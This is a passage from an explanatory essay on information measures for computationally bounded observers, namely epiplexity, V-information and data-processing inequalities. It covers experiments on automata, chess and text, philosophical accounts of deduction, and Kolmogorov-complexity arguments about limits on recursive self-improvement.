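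Rule 15 is easy to predict because each step only flips every value and shifts the row one place to the right. After 48 steps the flips cancel, so if the ends of the row are joined, the result is the starting row shifted 48 places to the right. Rule 30's output was effectively noise to the networks. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide, and the networks gradually learned to predict some of this behavior. The three generating programs have the same length and do the same amount of work, so neither program length nor running time determines how much structure a network finds in the output.

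These results apply to transformers, not to every program that runs in the same time. An ordinary program can apply any of the rules 48 times in a few lines of code, which takes about 5 billion cell updates for the whole dataset. Just running the smallest transformer in the experiment, with roughly 3,000 weights, takes about 600 billion operations. So by the formal definition, all three rules have almost no epiplexity or time-bounded entropy at these time limits, given the starting rows.

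Finzi and colleagues allow a narrower definition that limits the observer to models a particular architecture and training method can reach. Their measurements make sense as estimates of that quantity. They also list the fixed architecture as a source of error. They expect such errors to be minor in most cases, but for these automata the architecture determines the result.

A later paper, *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026), shows how much a network's architecture can matter. A standard two-layer transformer with 166,000 weights scored 25.8 out of 100 on automata it had not seen before. A transformer of nearly the same size, with an added component for 3×3 patches of the last frame, scored 99.9. One specialised network scored 100 with 2,600 weights. Making the standard transformer bigger did not reliably help. The four-layer version scored 85.6, but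 the eight-layer version scored 52.7.

### When predicting is harder than generating

Finzi and colleagues tested their murder-mystery argument by hiding some of the generator's input from the network. The generator applied rule 30 four times to a random row of 32 cells. The network received the starting row without its first h cells, with h from 0 to 5, and predicted the final row.

The loss settled at h bits, the lowest possible value, because the 2ʰ ways to fill the gap are equally likely. The training needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as would be expected if the network had learned to test all the possibilities in parallel and discard those that conflict with each output cell as it appears. Measured epiplexity also rose with h, although hiding more cells adds almost nothing to the generating program.

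The other test used Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. For each example, the generator drew a random table of these probabilities for eight symbols and used it to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. The network received the sequence and the table, with the entries for h of the eight symbols missing. It only has to look up probabilities when no entries are missing, but has to estimate them from the sequence so far when all are missing. When only some are missing, it has to do both, and measured epiplexity was higher in these cases than at either extreme. The final losses matched the theoretical best for a predictor that combines the two methods.

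The network learned to estimate probabilities from a sequence, although the program that generated its data contains no procedure for doing so. But a few lines of code can do the same by counting how often each symbol follows another. Similarly, with five hidden cells, an ordinary program can check all 32 possibilities with about 4,000 cell updates. These experiments are consistent with Finzi and colleagues' conjecture about epiplexity, but they can't distinguish unlimited growth from a modest fixed gap.

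A chaotic system gives a clearer example of structure that was absent from the input. The Lorenz equations describe a point moving through three-dimensional space, and small differences in its starting position grow rapidly. Finzi and colleagues drew starting points evenly from a box, recorded each to 10 bits of precision, and trained a network to predict the position after enough time for small errors to grow about 10¹³-fold. The loss and the estimated epiplexity were nearly the same whether or not the network saw the starting point, so the starting point didn't help. The network still learned roughly where points end up, on a shape like a pair of butterfly wings.

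A simulator alone would not be enough for this task, because the model also has to compute probabilities. A short program could approximate them by running a great many simulations, if the time limit allowed it. With less time, a model has to store a description of the butterfly.

### Structure that disappears with more computing

If learned patterns are a substitute for simulation, an observer with enough compute to simulate should not need them. Finzi and colleagues tested this with rule 54 over 64 steps. One group of networks predicted the final row directly. Another group also predicted intermediate rows, and the estimates counted the extra computation and symbols this required.

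At low budgets, the direct networks had the shorter total code, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, networks that wrote out a row every four steps had the shorter code, and total code length and epiplexity both dropped sharply. Networks that wrote out a row every 8, 16 or 32 steps never had an advantage, probably because each prediction was still too hard for the extra rows to be worthwhile.

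The step-by-step networks had probably learned the rule and were applying it repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues infer this from the code lengths and did not report looking inside the networks. If they are right, rule 54 behaves like the invented example of the pattern library and the exact simulator. High epiplexity can then be a sign of too little computing power, because an observer that learned about colliding patterns did not know more about the automaton than one that could run it.

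Text and photographs might also have a very short description in terms of basic physics, but Finzi and colleagues think that running it would take more computation than any observer has.

### Chess games in two orders

Processing can also rearrange data without adding anything. Finzi and colleagues took game records from the chess site Lichess and wrote each in two orders, with the moves either before or after the final board position. Working out the position from the moves is routine, but working out the moves from the position requires guessing how the game got there.

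They trained networks of 1 million to 160 million weights on about 5 billion tokens in each order. With enough compute, the board-first version had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, meaning the networks predicted it less well but learned more from it. At small compute budgets, the difference disappeared, perhaps because the networks learned only surface patterns that the two orders share.

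To test whether the extra structure was useful, the researchers trained a 10-million-weight network from each group on another 50,000 examples of a new task. The two networks did equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the board-first network was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

This fits the idea that training on high-epiplexity data produces more reusable skills, but the format of the tasks could also explain the result. In the evaluation task, the network reads a board and then predicts what follows, which the board-first network had done in training on every game. The moves-first network had only seen a board at the end. The puzzles came as sequences of moves, a format that favours the moves-first network if it favours either. A fairer test would use a format new to both.

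### Text, images and scaling laws

With the same networks, about 5 billion tokens of each kind of data, and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, web text had the most epiplexity, chess games came next, and small greyscale images had the least. The images had the most total information, but over 99% of it was unpredictable detail in individual pixels. Epiplexity was a tiny share of the total for all three. Qiu and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original paper, also found more learnable structure in text than in images, and very little in random or repeating strings.

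For much larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws, which are formulas for how a network's loss falls as it gets bigger and sees more data. For a very large network, the part of the loss that more data can remove is (D₀/u)ᵝ after u tokens, where D₀ and β are constants for that kind of data. The area above the final loss after M tokens is then

β/(1 − β) × D₀ᵝ × M¹⁻ᵝ.

Epiplexity is therefore higher for data from which a network keeps learning slowly for a long time than for data it learns quickly. Under the formula, the estimate also grows with the dataset. For text, β is 0.285, so doubling the amount of text multiplies the estimate by about 1.6. The table applies the formula to a trillion tokens, using the constants that Finzi and colleagues list.

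| Data | Estimated epiplexity, in billions of bits |
|---|---|
| Text | 90 |
| 16×16 images, as learned codes | 14 |
| Short 16×16 videos, as learned codes | 7 |
| 16×16 images, as pixels | 3 |

These figures assume unlimited computing. Finzi and colleagues also found that text had the most epiplexity at a budget of 10²⁵ operations, about what it took to train Meta's Llama 3 70B. They suggest this helps explain why training on text produces such general abilities. The comparison is rough, because replacing pixels with learned codes for image patches raises the estimate for images more than fourfold, and a trillion word fragments are not obviously the same amount of data as a trillion pixels. The figures also rely on the less rigorous prequential method, and on scaling laws that different research groups fitted to different networks.

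### Does more epiplexity make better training data?

A measure of learned structure would be most useful if it could identify good training data in advance. Finzi and colleagues re-analysed earlier experiments by Yiding Jiang and others with Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), a method that favours the parts of a training collection that are currently reducing the loss fastest. The networks had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 125 billion tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. ADO had produced better average results than ordinary sampling on seven tests and on two other text collections. Finzi and colleagues found that the data ADO selected also had higher prequential epiplexity.

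The higher epiplexity is expected, because favouring text on which the loss falls fast tends to increase the area under the curve. It's hard to tell how much the selection itself contributed. Su and colleagues later trained a smaller network on only the Pile's largest part, a collection of web pages, and it did better than one trained with ADO. They concluded that the Pile is a poor test of selection methods, and described the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks as "largely untested".

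In their own experiment, they trained a separate 124-million-parameter network on each of the five largest parts of the Pile. The networks' average accuracy on seven language tests had a correlation of 0.88 with the estimated epiplexity of their training data. With five data points, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The parts also differ in other ways that could affect accuracy, since general web pages are more similar to everyday language tests than computer code is.

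Su and colleagues then built EpiSelect, a selection method designed to increase epiplexity directly. During training, it fits a scaling law to the loss on each source of text and predicts how much epiplexity another token from that source would add. If the sources did not affect each other, this gain would be α(L − ε), where L is the current loss on a source, ε is the level that loss will eventually reach, and α measures how quickly the loss is approaching that level. EpiSelect samples more often from sources with a larger predicted gain. The table gives average percentage accuracy on ten tests after training on 15 billion tokens from a newer collection with 30 sources.

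| Network | No selection | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 38.7 | 39.4 | 39.5 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 42.2 | 42.8 | 43.3 |

Each figure averages three runs. For the smaller network, EpiSelect and ADO are effectively tied. For the larger one, EpiSelect leads by half a point, which is more than the variation between runs. This is better evidence than the re-analysis of ADO, because the researchers set out to raise epiplexity and then checked the effect. However, the effect is small, and the networks are tiny by current standards.

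Other researchers have tried to turn epiplexity into a score that a network can improve directly at every training step. *Compositional Objectives* tests one such score, proposed by Zhang and Levin in 2026, on images. A trainable network converts each image into a list of numbers. A fixed random network produces a different set of features, and a linear map W is fitted to predict the first list from the second. The score is

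½ × the sum of log₂(1 + ηsⱼ²),

where the numbers sⱼ measure how strongly W acts in each independent direction and η is a constant.

The score is quick to compute, but it rewards variety rather than usefulness. If η is 1 and the squares of the sⱼ add up to 4, the score is 1.16 bits when the whole total is in one direction and 2 bits when it is spread evenly over four. *Compositional Objectives* gives a mathematical example of two representations with the same score, where one allows perfect classification and the other is no better than guessing. Training on 1.28 million photographs with the original version of the score gave 3.2% accuracy at naming the object among 1,000 categories. Showing the fixed network partly masked images raised this to 7.0%, which is still low. A different score made the representation much easier to predict, but gave only 3.3% accuracy.

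Su and colleagues also tried generating text with high epiplexity, an experiment closer to the question of whether processing can create usable information. One copy of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, generated text, and a second copy trained on it. The first copy was rewarded when this training lowered the second copy's loss on all the text generated so far. The reward was meant to favour text that was neither trivial nor random. The process used no new human writing.

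After this training, the second copy's average score on seven language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. Text from an unmodified copy of GPT-2 already raised the score to 76.0, so most of the gain did not depend on the reward. One task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, accounts for 2.2 of the 2.8 points, and GPT-2's original score on that task varied widely between runs. The second copy also became worse at predicting real text. When both copies started from random weights instead of GPT-2's, the average score essentially did not change.

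## Do these measures break the data-processing inequality?

The claim that computation creates information can mean that processing data lets an observer learn more from them about a fixed target, such as the topic of a message or the label of a photograph. It can also mean that processing makes an object appear to contain more information, with no target involved. Separate classical inequalities rule out each of these for an observer with unlimited computing power.

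| What rises | Classical inequality | Bounded measure | Evidence for a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What X tells about a fixed target Y | I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) | V-information | Proved, by the XOR calculation |
| Apparent randomness of the object | H(f(X)) ≤ H(X) | Pseudoentropy, time-bounded entropy | Proved, if one-way functions exist |
| Learnable structure in the object | K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c | Epiplexity | A conjecture and experiments |

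All three inequalities still hold for the quantities they were proved for. When Xu and colleagues write that V-information violates the data-processing inequality, they mean that the inequality becomes false if V-information replaces mutual information.

Either kind of gain can occur without the other. Overwriting one of two fair coin tosses with their XOR raised the V-information about the XOR from 0 to 1 bit for logistic regression, but the data were still distributed like two fair coin tosses, so they looked no richer. A pseudorandom generator makes data look richer by turning a 256-bit seed into a million random-looking bits, but if it hides the seed well, an efficient observer can learn almost nothing about the seed from them. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) makes the same distinction for noisy channels, which generate information when they can turn one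 message into several different ones, though none of that information is about anything earlier in the chain.

### The inequality that survives

For a fixed target, a version of the data-processing inequality holds for bounded observers if V contains f∘t for every rule f in V. Here f∘t is the rule that computes t(x) from x and then makes the forecast that f would make from t(x). With no data, f∘t makes the same forecast as f.

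1. Using f on t(X) gives the same average loss as using f∘t on X.
2. V can therefore reach any loss with X that it can reach with t(X), so H_V(Y|X) ≤ H_V(Y|t(X)).
3. Processing X does not change H_V(Y|∅). Subtracting both sides from it gives

I_V(t(X)→Y) ≤ I_V(X→Y).

So if processing raises V-information, V must lack f∘t for at least one f, which means the observer can't process the data with t and then forecast with f within its own limits. In the XOR example, the rule with the score 20c − 10 is a logistic regression on c, but no logistic regression on a and b can reproduce it. The converse is false, because a step the observer can't carry out may also be useless to it.

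The data-processing inequality also holds for losses other than log-loss. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) proves it for any loss with a finite set of actions, provided the decision rules are unrestricted, because the best action for each x is at least as good as the one a rule would choose after seeing only the processed version of x. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) finds that restricted decision rules keep a data-processing inequality if processing the input and then applying a permitted rule is itself a permitted rule.

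Limits on computation usually come as a budget. Let V_s contain every rule that takes at most s steps, and suppose t takes r steps. V_s may not contain f∘t, but V_(s+r) does. If the observer can already forecast the overall frequencies of Y with s steps, then

I_s(t(X)→Y) ≤ I_(s+r)(X→Y),

where the subscript is the budget. The processed data are worth no more to the observer than the original data and r extra steps would have been. Avidan and colleagues' inequality for quantum circuits keeps the same kind of account.

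### What efficient processing can and cannot do

Running one polynomial-time program after another still takes polynomial time, so if V contains all efficient rules, no efficient processing can raise V-information about any target. The computational relative entropy that Meyer and colleagues defined for polynomially limited quantum observers also satisfies a data-processing inequality. Yet an efficient pseudorandom generator raises apparent randomness by nearly a million bits for the same class of observer. Efficient processing can thus make an object appear more random to this observer, but it can't increase what the observer can learn from the object about something else.

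Processing can help such an observer with a fixed target only if the processing is inefficient. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives an example, assuming one-way permutations exist. Let X be n random bits and f a one-way permutation. Somebody later names a random set of positions and asks whether X has an odd number of ones there. An observer who kept X can answer in linear time. An observer who kept f(X) has the same n bits of Shannon information, but no efficient method can use them to answer more than negligibly better than a coin toss. Inverting f therefore raises the V-information about the answer from almost 0 to 1 bit, but no efficient program can invert f.

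Most actual observers can't compute everything that polynomial time allows. A logistic regression or a twelve-layer neural network may be unable to compute t and then do its own computation on the result. Preprocessing can therefore help such a model even if a laptop could do it in a fraction of a second, which is why V-information rises so easily in practice.

### A matching limit on code length

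Finzi and colleagues list a similar property for the total code length, S_T + H_T. Let L_T stand for this total, and let t be a reversible function whose inverse is t⁻¹. Then

L_T′(t(X)) ≤ L_T(X) + |t⁻¹| + c,

where |t⁻¹| is the length of a program that undoes t, and T′ is T plus the time that program takes. The reason is that a model of the original data also yields a model of the processed data. To find the probability of a processed string, undo the processing and ask the old model. Finzi and colleagues' statement mentions only the program for undoing t, but their models must also be able to draw samples. For that, one would draw from the old model and then apply t, so this argument needs a short, fast program for t as well.

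V-information cannot rise if the observer could carry out the processing, and the total code length cannot rise much if the observer could also reverse it. A pseudorandom generator can be run quickly but not reversed quickly, so it could raise the total more. Finzi and colleagues therefore advise anyone who wants synthetic data to contain something interesting to avoid functions with simple, efficient inverses. But the limit applies only to the total, so epiplexity could still rise a lot if time-bounded entropy fell by about as much.

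In the chess experiment, a very short program can move the final board position from the end of each record to the beginning, or back again. By the formal definition, the two versions of the dataset must therefore have almost the same total code length, given slightly more time. Finzi and colleagues nevertheless measured more time-bounded entropy and more epiplexity when the board came first. Their networks had to predict each record strictly from left to right. The measured difference depends on this restriction, because a predictor that could rearrange the record before starting would not have the same difficulty. Their theorem about one-way permutations is unaffected, because it adds up separate entropies for the two stages of prediction.

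### Keys and other help from outside

Xu and colleagues' main example of created information is decrypting a message. The gain in V-information about the message's topic could come from a key the observer lacks or from a computation beyond its limits, and these two sources are easy to confuse.

Let Y be a one-bit message and K a one-bit key, both independent fair coin tosses, and let the ciphertext X be their XOR. (This is a one-time pad, the simplest unbreakable cipher.) X alone has no mutual information with Y, since for either value of X the message is equally likely to be 0 or 1. X and K together have 1 bit of mutual information with Y. The classical inequality allows this increase because the key was not computed from X. It is a second input to decryption, so the limit is what X and K reveal together.

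Suppose instead that the observer already holds both X and K but can use only logistic regression. This is the earlier XOR example with different letters. Computing the XOR raises the V-information without any outside input, and the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

RSA falls between these cases. Its public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor it can work out the private key. An observer with unlimited computing power can read the message from the ciphertext and the public key. The mutual information is therefore the same whether the owner hands over the private key, a code-breaker factors the product, or neither happens. The table assumes that the topic carries 1 bit of information and that the plain message fully reveals it.

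| What happens | Mutual information before and after | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| The owner of a one-time pad supplies the key | 0, then 1 | Outside |
| The observer has the pad's key and computes the XOR | 1, then 1 | Computation |
| A code-breaker factors the RSA product | 1, then 1 | Computation |
| The owner supplies the RSA private key | 1, then 1 | Outside, though computation could replace it |

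A reasonable test is whether the observer could have reached the same result with more computing time and no further contact with anyone. This is possible for RSA but not for a one-time pad. Mutual information registers outside help only when it is impossible. In practice, the owner of an RSA key who shares it still gives an outsider something valuable, and an otherwise self-contained program that receives the key has had help.

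Under V-information, an observer can count as knowing a key that it doesn't have. If the same key encrypts every message, the family of all fast programs includes one with the key written into it, so the ciphertext already counts as readable. Xu and colleagues avoid this by choosing a family of language-processing functions, which presumably does not include decryption. With a broader family, the key has to vary between messages to prevent this.

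The same question arises, less obviously, when a trained network turns photographs into features for a simpler classifier. Both the classical inequality and V-information treat the network as a fixed function t. But the network's weights may come from a million other photographs that people labelled, and those labels are evidence about what the new photographs show. In that case, a rise in V-information reflects past data as well as computation. The Kolmogorov inequality accounts for this because the term K(f) includes every bit of the weights, or of a key, that the program for f contains.

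### Measures with and without a cap

Some measures for bounded observers can never exceed mutual information. One is the accessible information used in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026). This is roughly the information about a target that an observer works out from the data within a budget. Whatever the observer works out is a function of the data, so by the classical inequality it can't contain more information about the target than the data does.

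Zenil's example is a search. One of n candidates is correct, the data determine which, and the observer can check b of them. Let n be 1,024 and b be 512. Before any checks, the observer's uncertainty is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. Half the time, one of the checks finds the answer and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise 512 candidates remain, all equally likely, with an uncertainty of 9 bits. The average left over is 4.5 bits, so the accessible information is 5.5 of the 10 bits. In general it is

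log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b).

This comes to 2.8 bits with 256 checks, 8 bits with 768, and all 10 bits with 1,023, since the last candidate needs no check. If someone else does the search and publishes the answer, the observer's total rises from 5.5 bits to the maximum of 10. The budget has to limit what the observer reads or finds. If any output counted, the observer could copy the data unread and get credit for everything in them.

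V-information can exceed mutual information. Let X be a random 256-bit seed and Y the million-bit output of a pseudorandom generator that gives a different output for every seed. The mutual information between them is 256 bits. Let V contain all efficient predictors. Without the seed, none of them can do noticeably better than treating the output as coin tosses, by Finzi and colleagues' theorem on pseudorandom output, so H_V(Y|∅) is about a million bits. With the seed, a predictor can run the generator and predict every bit with certainty, so H_V(Y|X) is zero. The seed therefore has almost a million bits of V-information about the output, nearly 4,000 times the mutual information. The output has at most 256 bits of V-information about the seed.

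To see where the extra bits come from, compare the observer with an unlimited one that has the same data. Call the difference between their lowest average losses the observer's penalty. The definitions then give

V-information = mutual information + penalty without X − penalty with X.

| Example | Mutual information | Penalty without X | Penalty with X | V-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, before the computer supplies it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
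| XOR, afterwards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Search with 512 checks | 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Seed and its million-bit output | 256 | about 999,744 | 0 | about 1,000,000 |

The penalty without X is zero whenever the observer can forecast the overall frequencies of Y, and V-information then stays below the cap. An observer can normally forecast these frequencies for a label with a few possible values, but not for the generator's output, whose real distribution is spread over only 2²⁵⁶ strings that no efficient predictor can pick out. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on testing datasets, write that usable information is less than mutual information because model families are limited. This holds for the classification tasks they discuss but not in general.

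Exceeding mutual information is also a different matter from rising under processing. The V-information in the XOR example rises but never passes the mutual information of 1 bit. The seed's V-information is far above the mutual information, yet no efficient processing of the seed can raise it further, because the family contains all efficient rules. Even inefficient processing has a limit when the target is fixed. It can reduce the penalty with X, but no forecaster of any kind can get below H(Y|X), so for every function t

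I_V(t(X)→Y) ≤ H_V(Y|∅) − H(Y|X).

### Created, or only made accessible?

Xu and colleagues say that computation can "create usable information", and Finzi and colleagues say more broadly that computation can create new information. Zhang and colleagues describe the same rise in V-information differently. They write that a feature computed from X creates nothing new and only makes the existing information more usable, so it does not violate the inequality. Some writers use both descriptions. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on AI in fundamental physics, says that V-information can be "created" through computation, and about two paragraphs later that processing makes previously inaccessible structure explicit.

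The best argument for "created" is that the information supposedly there all along is defined by an observer that does not exist. The mutual information between a ciphertext and its topic is what a reader with unlimited computing would gain. For every actual reader, the ciphertext was useless before decryption and useful afterwards, and a measure that stays the same leaves out the only change that mattered to them. Finzi and colleagues make this point about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules by playing against itself. They argue that, for an observer with limited computing, a description of the AlphaZero algorithm is not equivalent to the result of running it, which takes thousands of processor-hours. They also cite mathematics, where people learn new theorems without collecting data.

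Those who prefer "made accessible" can point out that repeating the XOR step undoes its gain. Saying that the second step destroyed a bit of information and that a third would create it again would be odd, since all three steps only rewrite the same two coin tosses. This description also explains why, in the XOR and search examples, computation can raise the observer's usable information to the mutual information but no further.

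For a fixed target whose overall frequencies the observer knows, "made accessible" seems more accurate than "created". It fits the seed less well, because the seed and the output share only 256 bits, so there were not a million bits to make accessible. A defender could answer that the remaining 999,744 bits are the observer's own penalty, and that the seed removes this penalty rather than supplying information. That is a fair description, but it gives up the idea that usable information is always part of the mutual information. For the apparent content of an object, "created" is hard to avoid if one accepts the bounded measures at all. A model of colliding patterns in a cellular automaton can be longer than the program that produced the data, so it is not simply a piece of that program.

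An early version of Zenil's paper claimed that a learner could escape the data-processing inequality by searching through computer programs and favouring short ones. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, such a learner would find the program "print even numbers" and predict 10 and 12. According to this version, the list of all programs, ordered by length, brings in outside information, so the learner can know more about the mechanism behind the data than the data contain. A later version withdraws the claim and holds that computation only makes information accessible.

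The withdrawal was right. Let M be the unknown mechanism and X the data. The list of programs does not depend on M, so anything the learner computes from X and the list has at most I(M;X) bits of information about M. A preference for short programs can still be very useful if the world contains many simple mechanisms. But mutual information is calculated as if the forecaster already knew how likely each mechanism is. The preference brings a real learner closer to that forecaster, which improves the learner's access to the information X already contains about M.

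### How can a deduction be informative?

Philosophers had a version of this argument long before V-information. The conclusion of a valid deduction is true in every situation where the premises are true, so it rules out no possibility that the premises left open. In the theory of semantic information that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap developed in the early 1950s, a sentence is informative to the extent that it rules out possibilities, and every logical truth has zero information. Yet people learn things from proofs. Jaakko Hintikka called the lack of an explanation for this the "scandal of deduction" in *Logic, Language-Games and Information* (1973).

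Hintikka's solution was to define two kinds of information. Depth information counts only the consistent possibilities, whether or not anyone can tell which they are. Surface information also counts possibilities whose contradictions do not show up at a given level of analysis. A deduction never raises depth information, but it can raise surface information by exposing a hidden contradiction. Like the classical measures, depth information assumes an ideal reasoner. Its ideal is even less attainable, because no algorithm can identify all the inconsistent possibilities in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some".

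Hintikka also thought that some deductions were "synthetic" in Kant's sense, meaning that the conclusion goes beyond what the premises contain. The early version of Zenil's paper also uses Kant's distinction, calling it analytic to predict a program's output and synthetic to run the program. But running a deterministic program on known input adds no mutual information either, so the distinction marks a gain only for a reasoner who could not have predicted the output.

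In *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009), Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected that Hintikka's account leaves propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", completely uninformative. An algorithm can settle any question in propositional logic by checking every combination of true and false, but 100 basic statements have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and no known method is efficient in every case. D'Agostino and Floridi therefore graded deductions by how far the reasoner has to go beyond the information it actually holds.

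Take the premises "p or q" and "p or not q". Neither establishes whether p or q is true, so simple rules such as "if one side of an 'or' is false, the other is true" cannot be applied. A reasoner has to make a temporary assumption. If q is true, the second premise gives p, and if q is false, the first one does, so p is true either way. D'Agostino and Floridi call these assumptions "virtual information", and they measure the depth of a deduction by how many of them have to be nested. For any fixed depth, an efficient algorithm can find everything that can be deduced at that depth, although the work grows more steeply as the depth increases.

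On this account, a conclusion is informative to a reasoner who cannot handle the depth it requires. Similarly, under the surviving inequality, processing helps only an observer who could not have done it within its own limits. But depth differs from computing time. A chain of a million simple steps with no temporary assumptions has depth zero, so its conclusion counts as uninformative even for a reasoner with time for only a thousand steps.

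## What ceilings on self-improvement were drawn from these theorems, and which survive?

A proof can give new information to a reasoner who lacked the time to find it. Similarly, a program that rewrites itself can gain information, because its later versions can use results that its earlier versions had not yet computed. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines could set off a chain of ever better designs. Several people have since argued that such a chain cannot get far, citing the theorems that processing cannot add information. They reason that if each version comes only from the version before it, the last version can contain no information that the first lacked.

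### A bound on the n-th program

Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, worked on an exact form of this argument in *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008). He wanted a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI) without outside help, so he excluded agents that receive information on how to improve and agents that change at random while an external test picks the winners.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sets out Mahoney's definitions. A goal gives a score to every number a program might print. A program has this goal if its score keeps rising, and never falls, as it gets more running time. Roughly, one program improves on another if it overtakes the other's score and never falls behind again. A special input, −1, makes each program print the code of its successor. The first program, P₁, is self-improving if the sequence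 P₁, P₂, P₃, … never ends and each program improves on the one before.

Mahoney's bound holds because P₁ and n together determine Pₙ. A short program can print it:

1. Start with the code of P₁.
2. Run the current program on the input −1 and put the output in its place.
3. Do step 2 a total of n − 1 times, then print the current program.

This program consists of a description of P₁, the number n and a few fixed lines. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses a code that stores a whole number n in at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits. With that code,

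K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c.

After a billion generations, the terms that depend on n come to about 40 bits, as much as five letters of ordinary text.

Yampolskiy gives the bound as O(log n), which absorbs the fixed term K(P₁), and infers that only "a very limited amount of knowledge gain" is possible in practice. This doesn't follow, because Kolmogorov complexity does not measure performance. Suppose the goal is to print large numbers, and let Pᵢ print i × t when it has t steps to run. On the input −1, Pᵢ prints its own code with i + 1 in place of i. This sequence meets Mahoney's definition. Given the same large t, the billionth program scores a billion times as high as the first, although it is only about 40 bits more complex.

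Mahoney himself called the self-improving program he had written "rather trivial". He also granted, in an exchange quoted in *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), that his definitions do not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program that would do better with more running time. Kolmogorov complexity does not take running time into account.

### Levin's conservation theorems

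The computer scientist Leonid Levin proved theorems about knowledge of something in particular, which is closer to what the ceiling argument needs. For two individual strings, he defines mutual information as

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

the number of bits saved by describing them together. For two copies of one random million-bit string, this is about a million bits. For two strings from separate coin tosses, it is almost certainly close to zero.

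Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, an article that first appeared in 1984, proves that for any program f

I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + c.

Levin comments that "torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime". The constant in the theorem depends on f, and *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (2019) bounds it by K(f) plus a smaller constant. A program's own code and stored data therefore count as information it already had. The theorem resembles the data-processing inequality, but *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that its proof needs much subtler arguments because it concerns single strings instead of averages.

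Random choices hardly help, because a second inequality of Levin's implies that a random process gains k bits of information about y with probability at most about 2⁻ᵏ. For example, a program that guesses 20 hidden coin tosses gets them all right only about one time in a million.

These theorems restrict very little when K(y) is small, as it is for the first million digits of π. By this measure, no string can have much information about those digits, whether or not anyone has computed them. The theorems matter for strings that no short program prints, such as most records of the outside world and the answers to some large families of mathematical questions.

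*Forbidden Information* (Levin, 2013) considers one such family, the statements of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel had proved that no program can generate a consistent set of axioms that settles all of them, but he thought mathematicians might still settle them by recognizing new axioms as evident. Levin proves that a consistent set of yes-or-no answers to every n-bit statement must contain nearly n bits of information about a particular sequence that no program can compute. A program that makes random choices would produce such answers with probability of only about 2⁻ⁿ.

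Levin adds a postulate to rule out every other method. If n bits are enough to define one sequence mathematically and k bits are enough to locate another in the physical world, the two share fewer than n + k + c bits of information, where c is a constant. All mathematical publications would then contain little information about the full list of true arithmetical statements. Levin admits nobody can prove this postulate, and compares it with the impossibility of getting power from heat at a uniform temperature.

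### A ceiling on generality

Legg's theorem connects complexity with ability. A predictor guesses each bit of a sequence before seeing it, and has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. For any predictor, a simple program can generate a sequence that it never learns, by running the predictor and always printing the opposite of its guess. Suppose a predictor first guesses 0, then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. The resulting sequence is 101010…, which looks easy, but the predictor gets every bit wrong.

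The program that generates a sequence built to defeat a predictor is only a few lines longer than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to N bits must itself have a complexity of at least about N bits.

Together with Mahoney's bound, this gives the strongest form of the ceiling argument. Suppose a closed program has a Kolmogorov complexity of a million bits. Its billionth successor has a complexity of at most about 1,000,040 bits, plus a constant. If the constants are small, no version up to that point can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,100,000 bits, even with unlimited computing time and unlimited examples of each sequence. Because complexity can grow only logarithmically with the number of generations, the program would need more than 2⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ generations to gain the missing bits without outside information.

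The conclusion is correct, but it concerns learning every sequence up to a given complexity. Legg also shows that a very simple predictor can learn some sequences of any complexity. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros, because it makes no mistakes once the zeros begin. A program can therefore get much better at predicting the sequences it encounters without becoming more complex.

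Most million-bit programs are also far below this ceiling. Legg's construction of a predictor that comes close to it has to store the number of programs, up to a certain length, that print forever. No general method can compute that number, so a closed program could not count on finding it.

Legg notes that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count running time. Mahoney's derivation does not carry over in the same way, because the short program for Pₙ must first run all the earlier generations. By such a measure, Pₙ may be far more complex than P₁, so the two results no longer combine into a ceiling.

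### Does more intelligence require more complexity?

Anton (@atroyn on Twitter) argued for a broader limit. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes most of the argument. Anton defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world, and reasons that a more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity itself. Anton concludes that a program cannot print a more intelligent one, because it cannot print a program more complex than itself.

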